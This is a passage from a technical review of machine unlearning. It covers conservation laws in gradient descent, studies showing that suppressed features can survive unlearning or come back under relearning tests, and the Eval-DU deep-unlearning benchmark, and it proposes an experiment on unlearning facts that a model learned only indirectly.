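The example has no retain loss. If the question about the river is in the retain set of case B, and the retain loss is strong enough to hold $m$ at 0.5, only the readout $u$ can change. It falls by 0.05 a step, so the direct score takes 40 steps instead of three to reach zero, and the model can still answer the question about the river. But a retain loss can also protect the readout. If the same readout has to produce "Lisbon" for everyone else who lives there, training on those people holds $u$ in place, so $m$ changes instead.

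Real models also have many layers. If a score $s$ is the product of several weights, its slope with respect to weight $w_i$ is $s/w_i$, so the smallest weight still changes fastest. *Conservation Law Breaking at the Edge of Stability* (2026) proves a version of the law for ReLU networks of any depth without biases (constants that a layer adds to its scores). The difference between the sums of squared weights in neighbouring layers stays constant, because doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's leaves every output unchanged. However, we can infer little about any one fact from the total size of the layer that stores it.

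Experiments on image classifiers fit the weak-readout case fairly well. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) suggests that unlearning a class mainly changes how the final layer lines up with the features, not the features themselves. In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) found that about 92% of the squared forgetting gradient fell in the last layers of one network. Yet when they froze those layers, the outputs still forgot the class, so gradient descent can also produce forgetting by changing earlier layers.

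The choice of optimizer also matters. *Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024) shows that in a two-layer model much like the example, when the layers have different learning rates $\eta_u$ and $\eta_m$, the constant quantity becomes $\eta_m u^2-\eta_u m^2$. A higher rate for the readout therefore puts more of the change in the readout. With momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, conservation laws have to include time and the speed of the weights as well as the weights themselves (*Keep the Momentum*, 2024). Adam, a very common optimizer, rescales its steps so that weights with small gradients move about as far as weights with large ones. In case A, $u$ and $m$ would then fall by similar amounts, and $m$ would be near 1.5 when $u$ reached zero. The readout would still vanish first, but the feature would lose a quarter of its strength instead of 3%.

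The most important omission is nonlinearity, because a nonlinear network can suppress an answer without shrinking either the feature or its readout.

### Hiding a feature behind a threshold

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied a network small enough for them to trace every contribution. Its input $x$ is a list of 16 numbers. Each number represents one feature, which is present a tenth of the time. The network compresses the list into four numbers, $h$, and tries to reconstruct all 16:

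$$h = Ex, \qquad \hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(Uh+b).$$

The goal was to stop the network from reporting one feature, B. The column $e_B$ of the matrix $E$ carries B into the hidden numbers, so $e_B$ is the latent feature here. The readout consists of the row $u_B$ of $U$ and the bias $b_B$. The unlearning loss was the usual reconstruction error plus a penalty on the square of B's output.

In the largest experiment they trained 1,500 models, with 100 random seeds at each of 15 angles between the directions of B and another feature, A. The angles ran from perpendicular to exactly opposite. They kept $E$ fixed, which preserved the latent feature, and tested whether the suppressed readout still contained anything useful. They measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random input with B gets a higher score than a random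 input without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

After unlearning, the models in which A and B pointed in opposite directions scored 0.505. The researchers then restored one number, the bias, to its value before unlearning, and the score rose to 0.815. At the other angles it rose to between 0.810 and 0.817. A matched set of 30 models had scored about 0.85 before unlearning. But the recovery was incomplete. With a threshold allowing about 1% false alarms, the restored models with opposite directions detected only 35.5% of the inputs containing B.

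The arithmetic behind this is simple. If B is present alone with size $k$, the score before the ReLU is

$$(u_B\cdot e_B)\,k + b_B.$$

In all 100 models with opposite directions, $u_B\cdot e_B$ was still positive after unlearning, so B still raised its own score. But the bias had fallen so low that the total stayed below zero, and the ReLU set it to zero.

To check that they had recovered B itself and not just a larger output, Samanta and colleagues tried another patch that replaced the ReLU with the absolute value of the score. This also made the output larger, but the AUROC was 0.159, far worse than guessing, because the patched output responded more strongly to A than to B. A rise in the probability of a forgotten answer alone therefore doesn't show that the knowledge has returned.

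A model can also minimize the unlearning loss by hiding knowledge instead of removing it. With $E$ fixed, one way is to divide the best readout for ordinary reconstruction by 17, which makes B's output much smaller but leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged. Adam pushed most outputs to zero instead, but a perfect optimizer could have minimized the loss without making the model forget anything.

Restoring a bias does not always work. When the researchers added a trainable layer between the fixed $E$ and the output, restoring the bias raised the score only to 0.538, compared with 0.787 before unlearning. In another version, they replaced the ReLU with GELU, which has no hard cut-off. The typical size of B's output fell to about a twentieth of its earlier value, but the AUROC stayed at 0.851, so the output was smaller but no less informative. Restoring the bias also requires a saved copy of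 the old one, which someone with only the unlearned model would not have.

### How training on other outputs can weaken a feature

The results were very different when Samanta and colleagues also trained $E$, at the same learning rate as the readouts. The length of $e_B$ fell from 0.2 to 0.0023, and restoring the bias did nothing (0.501). To find out which part of the loss was responsible, they further trained 30 models that had already stopped reporting B, in three ways. They also tested each model with a linear probe for B on the four hidden numbers.

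| Further training | Length of $e_B$ | Linear probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2000 | 0.867 |
| The other 15 outputs, with B in the inputs as usual | 0.0025 | 0.508 |
| The other 15 outputs, with B always set to zero | 0.2000 | 0.702 |
| Only B's own output | 0.1756 | 0.882 |

Training the other outputs almost eliminated $e_B$, although B's own output had no loss. Training B's own output had much less effect, probably because the ReLU had already set that output to zero, so it passed back no gradient.

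The explanation is interference. In this experiment B is statistically independent of the other 15 features, so it can't help to predict them, but it shares four hidden numbers with them and disturbs their reconstruction. Samanta and colleagues prove this for a simplified case. Let $r$ be the retained features, $\xi$ the amount by which B differs from its average, $\sigma_B^2$ its variance and $v$ its direction in the hidden numbers. Suppose the network reconstructs $r$ as $f_0(r)+C(r)\,v\,\xi$, where $f_0$ and $C$ do not change during training or depend on $\xi$. In the squared error, the cross term averages to zero because $\xi$ is independent of $r$, which leaves

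$$L(v) = L(0) + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{n}\,v^\top H v, \qquad H = \mathbb{E}\left[C(r)^\top C(r)\right],$$

with $n=16$. The extra term is never negative, so gradient descent shrinks every part of $v$ that affects the retained outputs. Any part that doesn't affect them stays as it was.

This result partly supports the assumption. While a model still has to output B, the reconstruction loss maintains the feature. In a control that trained $E$ without any penalty on B, $e_B$ grew to 0.34 on average. Once unlearning has suppressed the output, the feature no longer helps reduce the loss, and training on the retain set can weaken it. Long training can also remove features without a forget set. *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning* (2026) derives conditions under which this happens in a very wide two-layer network.

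Indirectly learned knowledge, however, doesn't fit the theorem's conditions well. The theorem requires B to be independent of everything the model retains, but a model infers that the cousin lives in Lisbon because her home is correlated with trams, sardines and time zones. Samanta and colleagues note that when features are correlated, keeping part of B's contribution can lower the reconstruction loss. In one dimension, suppose a retained target contains a part $k\xi$ and the network contributes $cv\xi$, with $c$ fixed. The loss is then $\sigma_B^2(cv-k)^2$ plus a constant, which is smallest at $v=k/c$. Training would maintain the feature at that strength instead of removing it. Keeping the letters in the retain set therefore probably preserves what the model inferred from them.

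A retain set unrelated to the cousin may not affect the feature at all. When B never appeared in the inputs, the length of $e_B$ did not change. Retain training can shrink a feature only if the retain set contains text that activates the feature but that the feature doesn't help predict. Ordinary retain sets may contain little such text about any particular fact.

B had nearly vanished after training on the other outputs, but a more flexible probe, built from decision trees, still detected it with an AUROC of 0.718, compared with 0.931 before. Adding a little random noise to the hidden numbers lowered the AUROC to 0.506, so the remaining signal was real but very faint. Samanta and colleagues don't claim that large language models behave the same way.

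### Why deletion can require new features

Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) prove in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* that a model may have to learn something new, as well as remove something, to match an oracle.

In the paper's construction, a network predicts a label $y$, which is 1 or −1. Each input contains a shortcut $s$ that reveals the label, and a pair of numbers $\tilde{z}$ based on two coin flips, $z_1$ and $z_2$, each 1 or −1. The product $z_1z_2$ is an XOR pattern, equal to 1 when the flips agree and −1 when they differ, so neither flip alone gives any information about it. The forget set is a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data, which can be arbitrarily small. The strength of the shortcut is $c$.

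| Group | Share of data | Label $y$ | Shortcut $s$ | Pair $\tilde{z}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain set | $1-\varepsilon$ | $z_1z_2$ | $cy$ | $\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,(z_1,z_2)$ |
| Forget set | $\varepsilon$ | $-z_1z_2$ | $cy$ | $\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}\,(z_1,z_2)$ |

The shortcut works in both groups, but the XOR pattern gives the right label in the retain set and the wrong one in the forget set. Dolgova and colleagues chose the scales so that these two effects cancel, which makes the average of $y\,\tilde{z}_1\tilde{z}_2$ over all the data $(1-\varepsilon)\varepsilon-\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)=0$.

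The network computes

$$f = as + \tfrac{1}{2}(p\cdot\tilde{z})^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(q\cdot\tilde{z})^2,$$

where the number $a$ and the vectors $p$ and $q$ are its weights. It can represent the XOR pattern because a product is a difference of two squares. The vectors $p$ and $q$ start out equal, so their squares cancel, and on the full data there is no signal to separate them. Only $a$ grows.

To compare what different models learn, Dolgova and colleagues measure the strength $\lambda$ of a feature by how much it varies across the data. Let $\lambda_s$ be the strength of the shortcut, $\lambda_-$ that of the difference between the two squares (the XOR feature), and $\lambda_+$ that of their sum, which has no effect on the answer. Theorem 4.1 describes what happens as training time $t$ goes to infinity:

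$$\text{full data:}\quad \frac{\lambda_s}{\lambda_+}\to\infty, \qquad \lambda_-=0 \text{ at all times};$$

$$\text{retain set only:}\quad \frac{\lambda_s}{\lambda_-}\to 0, \qquad \frac{\lambda_s}{\lambda_+}\to 0, \qquad \frac{\lambda_+}{\lambda_-}\to(1-2\varepsilon)^2.$$

The original model relies entirely on the shortcut and never learns the XOR feature. The oracle relies more and more on the XOR feature, until the shortcut is negligible by comparison. This happens because, without the forget set, nothing cancels the XOR signal, so the products of weights that represent it grow exponentially while $a$ grows only linearly. Erasing features from the original model therefore can't produce the oracle, because the original model lacks the oracle's main feature.

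Theorem 4.2 asks whether output-based unlearning makes the switch. The method is random labelling, which trains the model on the forget set with labels chosen by coin flip. With two classes this has the same target as maximum entropy, since the best response to random labels is to give each class a probability of one half. The theorem states that, as unlearning time goes to infinity,

$$\frac{\lambda_s}{\lambda_-}\to\frac{1-\varepsilon}{2\varepsilon},$$

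and that ordinary training on the retain set at the same time doesn't change this limit. If the forget set is 1% of the data, the shortcut ends up 49.5 times as strong as the XOR feature. In the oracle the ratio goes to zero.

To derive the limit, let $g=p_1p_2$, the product of the two entries of $p$. During unlearning, the network's output on a forget-set example is $z_1z_2\,[-ac+2(1-\varepsilon)g]$. Training on random labels drives this output to zero, so $ac=2(1-\varepsilon)g$. The strengths are $\lambda_s=a^2c^2$ and $\lambda_-=8\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)g^2$, and dividing one by the other gives the stated ratio. The model keeps the shortcut but ends up completely undecided about the forget set, because it has learned just enough of the XOR pattern to cancel the shortcut there.

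Gradient ascent does better. It eventually reaches the oracle's balance between the two features, but Theorem 4.3 shows that this can take almost as long as training the oracle from scratch. It is slow because the original model is very confident in its correct answers on the forget set, which makes the gradient of the log-loss tiny.

The construction is artificial, since the original model fails to learn the XOR feature only because the two groups cancel exactly, but it still gives a reason for caution about using the oracle as a standard for indirectly learned knowledge. If a document states where the cousin lives, a model may learn her city from that statement and make little use of the hints in her letters. An oracle trained without the document can learn her city only from the letters, so it may rely on those hints more than the original model did.

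Dolgova and colleagues also prove that agreement on outputs can be fragile. Suppose an unlearned model and an oracle give the same outputs on a set of inputs, and each then takes one training step that changes only the readout. Summed over the possible training examples and suitably scaled, the squared disagreement that results is

$$\left\|\Phi_{\text{oracle}}\Phi_{\text{oracle}}^\top-\Phi_{\text{unl}}\Phi_{\text{unl}}^\top\right\|_F^2,$$

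where each row of $\Phi$ contains a model's features for one input, and the norm adds up the squares of all the entries. The models stay in agreement only if their features have the same dot products for every pair of inputs. Case A shows the problem in miniature. Suppose unlearning stops exactly at $u=0$, where $m$ is about 1.94, and compare the result with a model in which both weights are zero. Both give "Lisbon" a score of zero. One step of size 0.1 that changes only $u$ to raise the score brings the first model to $0.1m^2$, or about 0.375, and leaves the second at zero.

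To see whether real networks switch features as an oracle does, Dolgova and colleagues tried eight unlearning methods to remove 20 of the 100 classes from a small image classifier. Retraining from scratch made some features disappear and others emerge, to a similar extent. None of the eight methods came close to matching the retrained models' features on the forget set, although most did well on standard accuracy tests. The missing features also made the network less useful for recognizing flowers. When each network was frozen and given a new readout trained for that task, the retrained model reached 90.3% accuracy and the one unlearned with random labels reached 75.5%.

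## Experiments that vary how a fact was learned before it is unlearned

In the two-weight example, what unlearning removes depends on whether the feature behind a fact is weak or only the readout for its direct question is weak. Researchers can't look up which case applies to a given fact in a language model, but they can vary how a model learns a fact, apply the same unlearning method each time and compare what is left. The studies below all teach facts by stating them, so they test the assumption about indirectly learned knowledge only by analogy.

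The strength of the analogy depends on the sense in which a fact is weakly learned. A fact is rare if few training examples bear on it. It is shallow if the model learned it during a short round of fine-tuning and not during pretraining, the long first stage of training on a huge body of text. It is indirect if no example states it. A fact can have some of these properties without the others. The author of an obscure novel is a rare fact, but some web page probably states it. The identity of City 50337 was shallow and indirect but not rare, since thousands of training examples bore on it.

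### Rare facts

*Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach, 2025) tested how a fact's rarity affects unlearning, using 10,000 invented people. Each person had a six-sentence biography giving a birthday, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work, with a question and answer for each fact. The researchers trained four small models from scratch, with 20 million to 210 million weights, on all the biographies. One sixth of the people formed a low-count group, whose biographies appeared at the normal rate. Another sixth formed a high-count group, whose biographies appeared ten times as often, in varied wordings.

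The models also trained on questions and answers, but only about a separate half of the people, who later served as the retain set. A model therefore had to draw on the biography to say where someone in the high-count or low-count group worked. By the end of training, the models scored about 80% on such questions for both groups.

Unlearning used only questions and answers about one attribute, such as the employer, but not the biographies. The methods were gradient ascent with a retain term, refusal training, and SimNPO, a variant of NPO that drops the comparison with the original model and adjusts for answer length. When the smallest model unlearned employers by gradient ascent, its score on the questions fell well below 20% at a similar pace for both groups, so rarity made no difference by this measure.

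The researchers then gave each model a biography that stopped just before the employer and let it continue. On this test, the model that had unlearned the high-count group scored about 20 points higher on its targets than the model that had unlearned the low-count group. The same pattern appeared with SimNPO, with other attributes and at every model size.

The two tests probably disagree because they depend on different parts of what the model learned. Neither group's questions had appeared in training, so the model answered them using a general ability to extract facts from stored biographies, which it had learned from questions about other people. Unlearning seems to have damaged that ability for everyone. Scores on questions about uninvolved people fell by 25%, while their biography completion scores fell by only 10%. Completing a biography depends more directly on the biographies themselves,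 which the model had seen ten times as often for the high-count group.

The low-count result supports the assumption. Training against an answer to a question also damaged the model's knowledge of the biography, which was not in the forget set, and the damage was greater when the model had seen the biography less often. However, larger models lost more of their ability to answer the questions and kept more of the biographies. The largest model in this experiment was tiny by current standards, so a rare fact might survive better in a model that people use.

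Refusal training was an exception. Biography completion stayed at 98% or above for both groups, even though the models had learned to answer the questions with "I don't know". Krishnan and colleagues suggest that the models simply memorized this new reply.

They then repeated the test on OLMo-7B, a language model whose pretraining data is public. For each fact, they counted how often its two parts, such as a country and its capital, occurred within 200 tokens of each other in that data. They compared 100 facts with low counts to 100 with high counts, and used facts with counts in between as the retain set.

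| Type of fact | Median count, rare facts | Median count, frequent facts |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals of countries | 4,897 | 1,749,344 |
| Mixed facts from Wikipedia | 226 | 185,913 |
| Authors of books | 124 | 21,362 |

After unlearning, the model sometimes stopped correctly answering reworded questions about the frequent facts. But when the prompt contained both the question and the right answer, and the test compared the probabilities of "True" and "False", performance on the frequent facts stayed at 99% or above. For a similar loss of general ability, performance on the rare facts fell further on both tests.

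These counts fit the assumption less well than they seem to, because a passage that mentions both Paris and France need not say that one is the capital of the other. The counts therefore include indirect evidence as well as plain statements. A fact that thousands of passages imply but none states could have a high count, which would place it among the facts that are hard to unlearn. Even the "rare" capitals have a median of nearly 5,000 passages each, so they are not weakly supported. The experiment shows that less evidence makes unlearning easier, but it does not separate stated evidence from implied evidence.

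### How the training text presents a fact

Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, kept the facts the same and varied the texts that models learned them from. They used two sets of facts, one about the families and lives of 100 invented people and the other from TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors. They fine-tuned models with 2 to 7 billion weights on several versions of the texts, then unlearned some of the facts using wordings that the models had not seen.

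They used two unlearning methods, plain gradient ascent and task vectors. The task vector method trains a copy of the model until it overfits the forget set, then subtracts a multiple of the resulting weight change from the original model. Both methods use a loss that depends only on outputs. A further check using gradient difference led to the same conclusions.

The researchers scored each method by running it at increasing strengths and measuring how much forget-set and retain-set knowledge was left, each as a share of its starting value. They plotted one against the other and took the area under the curve. Higher areas are better, and an area of 0.5 means both kinds of knowledge disappeared at the same rate, so the unlearning was not selective. The results below are for gradient ascent with one text per fact in the forget set.

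| Training texts | Llama2-7B, families | Gemma2-2B, families | Llama2-7B, TOFU authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One text per fact | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Three paraphrases of each forget-set fact, one text for the rest | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Three paraphrases of each retain-set fact, one text for the rest | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Three paraphrases of every fact | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Everything about a person packed into one passage | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
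| The same passages, but unlearning everything about some people | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Packed passages with a separate sentence for each fact | 0.61 | 0.57 | not reported |

Facts that the model learned from several paraphrases were harder to unlearn. But paraphrasing every fact made unlearning slightly easier, and paraphrasing only the retain set generally helped too. (The preprint, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), reported only that paraphrasing helps.) Using three paraphrases also tripled the number of training texts, with the same number of passes through the data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of varied wording from that of repetition. Unlearning seems to depend on how strongly the model learned a fact compared with the facts it should keep. This favors the assumption, because the model may well learn a fact less strongly when it learns it indirectly than it learns the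 plainly stated facts around it.

Results were worse for the packed passages. Each passage summarized everything about one person in a single paragraph, written in three versions, and the forget set contained only scattered facts from these paragraphs. With the family data, gradient ascent destroyed the facts that should have been kept about as fast as the facts that should have been forgotten. Results were better when the forget set included all the facts about each person in it, or when each fact had its own sentence.

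The models were about equally sure of the packed facts and the facts they had learned from one text each, so greater confidence in the packed facts does not explain this failure. According to the preprint, Llama2-7B gave the right word an average probability of 0.46 in new wordings of the packed facts and 0.47 in new wordings of the others. For Gemma2-2B, the figures were 0.40 and 0.39. Yet the models could selectively unlearn only one kind of fact, so a low probability for the answer is not a reliable sign that a fact will be easy to remove.

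Wu and colleagues suggest that the shared wording links the facts as the model learns them. They cite Allen-Zhu and Li, who found that after training on paraphrased biographies, a model's internal representation of a person's name can encode all the facts about that person. If so, training against one fact would also damage the others.

Indirect evidence may be an extreme case of this. The cousin's letters are about trams, sardines and clocks, and no sentence in them is only about where she lives. If her city is as entangled with these subjects as the packed facts were with each other, unlearning it might work only by also damaging what the model knows about them. The comparison is imperfect because the packed passages still state every fact, while the letters only imply her city.

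### Pretrained and fine-tuned facts

The strongest support for the assumption comes from a correction. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, wanted to distinguish removal from suppression. They consider questions whose answers are practically impossible to guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the true answer, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning procedure. Removal is complete if

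$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0,$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. In other words, if the answer had been 1949, the unlearned weights would not be predictably different.

Nobody can compute this for a large model, so the researchers approximate it with a relearning test. They choose facts that give no information about one another, unlearn all of them, and split them at random into a set $T$ and a smaller set $V$. They then train the unlearned model on $T$ and test it on $V$. Training on $T$ can't teach the facts in $V$, so if the model answers questions about $V$ correctly, the information must still have been in its weights. If it fails, the information may be gone, or the test may have missed it.

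Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts in $T$ and 157 in $V$. The facts came from four sources: the years of twentieth-century events, a general knowledge test, the WMDP questions with near-duplicates removed, and randomly generated birthdays. The model had learned the first three during pretraining, and the researchers added the birthdays by fine-tuning.

The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. The researchers unlearned plain sentences but tested with multiple-choice questions, and they accepted a loss of at most 5% in retain-set accuracy. They measured success by

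$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}.$$

The recovery rate for pretrained facts was at least 88% with every method. Even when the researchers dropped the retain loss and let unlearning damage the model freely, the facts often came back.

For the birthdays, however, the recovery rate was below 35% after gradient difference or training on wrong answers, both of which are output-based. Since the original model's accuracy can't exceed 100%, the unlearned model must have answered fewer than 35% of the questions correctly. Guessing among four options gives 25%, and a model that had never seen any of the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after training on $T$. By this test, output-based unlearning had removed nearly all the information. RMU, the representation-based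 method, had not, since its recovery rate was still high.

An earlier version of the paper reported the opposite. Its birthday data mistakenly listed a few names more than once with different birthdays, and with that data the facts came back after unlearning. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them with unique names and reran the experiment. The corrected result is evidence that output-based unlearning can remove a fact, and not just hide it, when the model learned the fact shallowly. Deeb and Roger suspect that the changes made by fine-tuning are superficial and easy to reverse.

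The result is also narrow. It comes from one dataset, and a few duplicate names reversed it, for reasons the paper does not explain. The birthdays were also shallow but not indirect, because the training data stated each one outright. And because they were random, nothing else the model knew depended on them. In terms of the two-weight example, a birthday has few if any readouts besides the one for its own question to keep its feature strong, whereas the cousin's city has several.

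Another experiment with random birthdays confined learning and unlearning to different layers. The researchers first fine-tuned only the first half of the model's layers, until it answered 98% of the birthday questions correctly. They then froze those layers and ran gradient difference on the second half, with other random birthdays as the retain set. Accuracy fell to 35% on the forget set and was 82% on the retain set. After training on $T$, accuracy on the forgotten birthdays quickly rose to 83%. Facts learned in the early layers can therefore survive unlearning that changes only the later layers.

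Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, found a similar difference between pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge in models that handle images as well as text. They compared real faces with invented people, and real landmarks with invented ones. LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct had learned the real examples in pretraining, and the researchers taught them the invented ones by fine-tuning. They then applied NPO to each set with identical settings.

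Knowledge of the invented people and places dropped sharply during the first pass through the forget set, while knowledge of the real ones declined much more slowly. Averaged over eight unlearning methods, the gap was in the same direction but smaller, partly because some methods barely removed anything and others badly damaged the model. The researchers used LoRA for both teaching and unlearning, so the results may differ when all the weights can change. The comparison also measures how fast the answers disappear, which doesn't show that the underlying knowledge is gone.

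They also give a theoretical reason for the difference. If a fact arrived through fine-tuning, going back to the weights from before fine-tuning removes it at no cost to older knowledge. For a pretrained fact there is no such earlier model. Suppose unlearning must lower the model's score on the fact by $\gamma$, and that moving the weights a distance $d$ can lower this score by at most $Kd$. The weights must then move at least $\gamma/K$. Suppose also that such a move can improve the score on the knowledge to keep by at most $\varepsilon_0 d$, and that it always brings a penalty of at least $\mu d^2/2$. The loss of retained knowledge is then at least

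$$d\left(\frac{\mu d}{2}-\varepsilon_0\right)\ \ge\ \frac{\gamma}{K}\left(\frac{\mu\gamma}{2K}-\varepsilon_0\right),$$

which is positive if $\varepsilon_0<\mu\gamma/2K$.

The argument's weak point is its penalty, which in effect assumes that every change to the weights hurts the retained knowledge. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is strong. The argument also shows only that a solution with no penalty exists for fine-tuned facts, not that NPO or gradient ascent will find it. Finally, the argument depends on when the model learned a fact, not how directly. Restoring the earlier weights would remove the identity of City 50337 as completely as it removes a birthday. A fact that a model inferred during pretraining falls under the pretrained case, even if no document stated it.

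### When the forget set does not match what the model knows

Developers often don't know which facts a model has learned indirectly, whereas the researchers in the experiments so far knew what their models had learned. In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the forget set doesn't match what the model learned. They divided 15 facts about each of 20 TOFU authors into three groups of five. The model learned two of the groups, but the forget set contained only one of those two. In a second run, the researchers also added the third group, which the model had not learned, to the forget set.

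The table gives the average probability of the right answer before and after 60 steps of gradient ascent.

| Facts | Before | After unlearning only learned facts | After adding facts the model never learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned and in the forget set | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Learned, about the same authors, but left out | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| About other authors (retain set) | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

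The facts that the forget set left out declined only about as much as facts about unrelated authors. Their loss was general damage to the model and not forgetting that spread from one fact about an author to another. The researchers reached the same conclusion from the gradients. If $g_F$ is the gradient of the answer loss on the forget set and $g_D$ the gradient on some other set of facts, then one small step of gradient ascent with step size $\eta$ raises the loss on those facts by about

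$$\eta\,\langle g_F,g_D\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets stand for the dot product. For the omitted facts, this increase was almost the same as for the retain set throughout unlearning.

So if someone asks a developer to delete a few facts about them, they can't rely on the model to lose the rest. They probably can't rely on it to lose what it has inferred about them either, unless those inferences depend closely on the facts in the request. The TOFU facts are mostly separate details about an author, so this experiment provides little evidence about inferences that depend on each other.

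Adding facts that the model had never learned hardly improved forgetting, but it did much more harm to everything else. This matters for faintly known facts because gradient ascent can affect them in much the same way as unknown ones. For a one-token answer with probability $p$, the slope of $\log p$ with respect to that token's score is $1-p$. The slope is 0.005 at a probability of 0.995 and 0.95 at a probability of 0.05, which is 190 times as large. Gradient ascent therefore pushes hard on a faintly known answer from the first step. This is consistent with the answer's probability falling quickly, but it gives reason to doubt that removing weak knowledge must do little harm to the rest of the model.

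Kim and colleagues propose building the forget set from the model's own answers. They question the model about a person, ask follow-up questions about the details, and keep the claims that it repeats consistently. The method doesn't depend on which document, if any, contained a claim, so in principle the forget set could include facts that the model had inferred. This would partly solve the problem of having no document to unlearn.

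The method is imperfect even for stated facts. In a forget set it built for TOFU, 54% of the items were things the model had never been taught, compared with 68% and 91% for two simpler ways of generating one. It would also miss knowledge that a model can use but not state. For example, the models trained on coin flips revealed a coin's bias mainly through slight differences in probability.

### The missing experiment

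No published study seems to have tried to unlearn a fact that a model learned only indirectly, and existing results lead to conflicting predictions. If indirectly learned facts behave like random birthdays, output-based unlearning should remove them almost completely. If they behave like facts in packed passages, it should be unable to remove them without also removing the information around them.

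The city task from research on out-of-context reasoning would be a good starting point. Researchers could fine-tune one model on two groups of numbered cities. The training examples would give only distances to other places for one group, as they did for City 50337, and would state which city each number stands for in the other. The knowledge would be shallow in both groups, and the researchers could use equal numbers of examples, so that the groups differed mainly in how directly the model learned each city's identity. They would then use the same output-based method on both groups to make the model unlearn the answer to "Which city is this?" Afterwards, they could ask the model about each city's country and local food, and run a relearning test.

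The two groups would need to start with similar probabilities for the right answer. GPT-3.5 often failed to name the inferred cities, and it would probably do better on cities whose names it had read. If the inferred answers start with lower probabilities, a short round of unlearning may well make them disappear from the model's outputs first, regardless of how much knowledge the model retains. The experiment would then seem to confirm the assumption without having tested it.

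The researchers would also need one run with the distances in the retain set and another without them, because training on the distances could keep teaching the model the city's identity. Only the run without them would show whether unlearning removes the inferred fact when the model is no longer trained on the evidence for it.

An experiment of this kind would still not test facts learned during pretraining. To test those, one could adapt the invented biographies from Krishnan and colleagues so that some never name a person's employer but mention its products, its founder and the street where it has its office. But models small enough to train cheaply from scratch are far smaller than GPT-3.5 and may not be able to infer the employer from these clues.

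## Tests of whether an unlearned fact can be worked out from what remains

Suppose a language model has learned that Anna is Ben's mother, that Ben is Clara's father and that Anna is Clara's grandmother. A developer then trains it to stop naming Anna as Clara's grandmother. If the model still gives the other two facts when asked, a user can work out the third from them, and the model may be able to do so too.

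GPT-3.5 seems to have inferred the identity of City 50337 during fine-tuning and stored the result. But a model can also combine two facts only when a question requires it, in which case there is no stored conclusion for unlearning to erase. Training can still make the answer "Anna" improbable, but the model loses the knowledge only if it loses one of the two facts or the ability to combine them.

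### Deep unlearning

*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes deep unlearning as preventing a target fact from being deduced from the facts that the model keeps. Eval-DU, a benchmark whose first version dates from 2024, measures how close a method comes to this.

Let $K$ be the set of facts that the model knew before unlearning, $U$ the facts that it lost, and $k$ the target. A list of rules, such as "the mother of someone's father is their grandmother", determines which facts follow from others. Let $\Omega(S)$ be everything that follows from a set of facts $S$, including $S$ itself. Deep unlearning succeeds if

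$$k\notin\Omega(K\setminus U).$$

Success-DU measures whether this condition holds. If the model loses only the fact that Anna is Clara's grandmother, the condition fails because the other two facts still imply that fact.

Recall gives partial credit. A minimal deletion set $M$ is a set of facts whose loss makes $k$ impossible to derive, although losing only some of them would not. In the family example there are two such sets. Both contain the grandmother fact, and each adds one of the two premises. Recall compares the model's losses with whichever minimal set they match best, and accuracy is the share of facts outside that set that the model still knows:

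$$\text{recall}=\max_M\frac{|U\cap M|}{|M|},\qquad \text{accuracy}=\frac{|(K\setminus M)\setminus U|}{|K\setminus M|}.$$

Suppose the record contains ten facts. A model that loses only the target has a recall of 1/2 and an accuracy of 1. A model that loses the target, the fact about Ben's mother and two unrelated facts has a recall of 1 and an accuracy of 6/8. Unlearning succeeds only when recall is 1, because any lower recall leaves at least one way to derive the target.

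In real families, a fact can be derived in more ways than this. If the record also lists Anna as the grandmother of Clara's brother, the same conclusion follows from that, and unlearning has to block this second derivation too. Deeply unlearning a single fact in Eval-DU can mean losing more than ten facts.

The 2024 experiments used four models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights, fine-tuned on invented family relations and biographies. Fifty-five target facts, five for each of 11 kinds of relationship, were unlearned one at a time. Each method was run at several strengths to measure the recall it reached while accuracy stayed above 0.8, and the accuracy it kept once recall passed 0.8. The table shows the averages for three output-based methods on the two larger models.

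| Method | Recall, Llama2-7B | Recall, Llama3-8B | Accuracy, Llama2-7B | Accuracy, Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| NPO | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Task vectors | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

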